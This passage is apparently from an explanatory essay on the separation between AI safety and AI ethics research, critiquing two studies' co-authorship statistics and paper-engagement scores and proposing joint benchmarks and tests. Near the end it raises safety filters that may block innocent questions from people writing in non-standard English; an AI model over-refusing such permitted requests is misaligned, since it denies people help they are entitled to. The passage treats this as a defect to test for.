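Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. Random mixing of two groups of similar size would give about 50 per cent, so the separation is substantial. But 51 per cent of the authors in the network had worked on both subjects, and the 83.1 per cent figure probably leaves them out or assigns each to one field. The study also reports that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' ties and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' ties stayed within their own field. With only two groups,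 those percentages produce an overall figure of exactly 83.1. The study is therefore good evidence that specialists mostly collaborate within their own field, but weaker evidence that the whole community is split in two.

The study also counted the steps from one researcher to another through a chain of co-authors. The table gives the percentage of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

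| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| 7 | 40.0 | 29.5 | 33.8 |

When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, 21.5 per cent of mixed pairs (one researcher from each field) were connected within five steps, compared with 16.9 per cent with the real labels, so the gap between the fields is real. Yet pairs of ethics researchers were less likely than mixed pairs to be connected within five steps, which suggests that ethics research is itself rather scattered. By seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for pairs within a field was no longer statistically significant.

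Roytburg and Miller stress how fragile the links between the two fields are. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, and the top 5 per cent lay on 88.1 per cent. However, shuffling the field labels gave similar figures of 52.9 and 86.4 per cent. Most of this concentration therefore seems to come from a few very prolific authors who connect the whole network, rather than from anything specific to the divide.

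Co-authorship counts also leave out people who read and use each other's work without writing together. To look for this kind of engagement, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score the text of 3,555 papers, about half from each field, on how seriously each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. The model classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Only 59 papers did what they call critical bridging, engaging with the disagreements while building something that serves both fields. Another 32, most of them from ethics, were openly hostile.

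"Disengaged" sounds worse than it is, because a paper on a better way to measure fairness has no particular duty to discuss loss of control, and most papers in any science ignore neighboring fields. The scoring was also uncertain, since the researchers' first independent ratings agreed only moderately with the model's. It is more telling that none of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged ones did. The two fields overlap much more on values and governance than on the engineering that determines whether a safeguard works.

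Neither study covers daily work inside companies. A fairness specialist and a weapons specialist at Microsoft may talk every week without publishing together. But companies hire from these fields, so they probably inherit some of the separation, whether they put the specialists in one team or two.

### Proposals for joint work

Roytburg and Miller want shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly. They also propose joint conference sessions with reviewers from both fields, and an exchange of methods. Safety researchers' tools for examining a model's internal workings could help find the source of a bias, while ethics researchers know how to involve the public in deciding which values a system should follow. A shared benchmark is useful if it reports the two results separately, because in a combined score a strong result on jailbreaks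 could hide a poor one on fairness.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify five opportunities: agreeing on what a test can prove, studying how safeguards interfere with each other, governing models with public weights, examining what happens when many AI systems interact, and bringing public oversight to the race between developers. The last includes audits and incident reporting, which ethics papers that bridge the fields rarely address.

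Studying conflicting safeguards is probably the best place for a company to start, because it could do much of this with tests it already has. Before adding a new weapons filter, it could run its fairness tests with the filter off and then on, to check whether innocent questions from people writing in non-standard English are blocked more often. After a change meant to reduce bias, it could repeat the weapons test. Before the release, either team might find that the other's fix had broken something.
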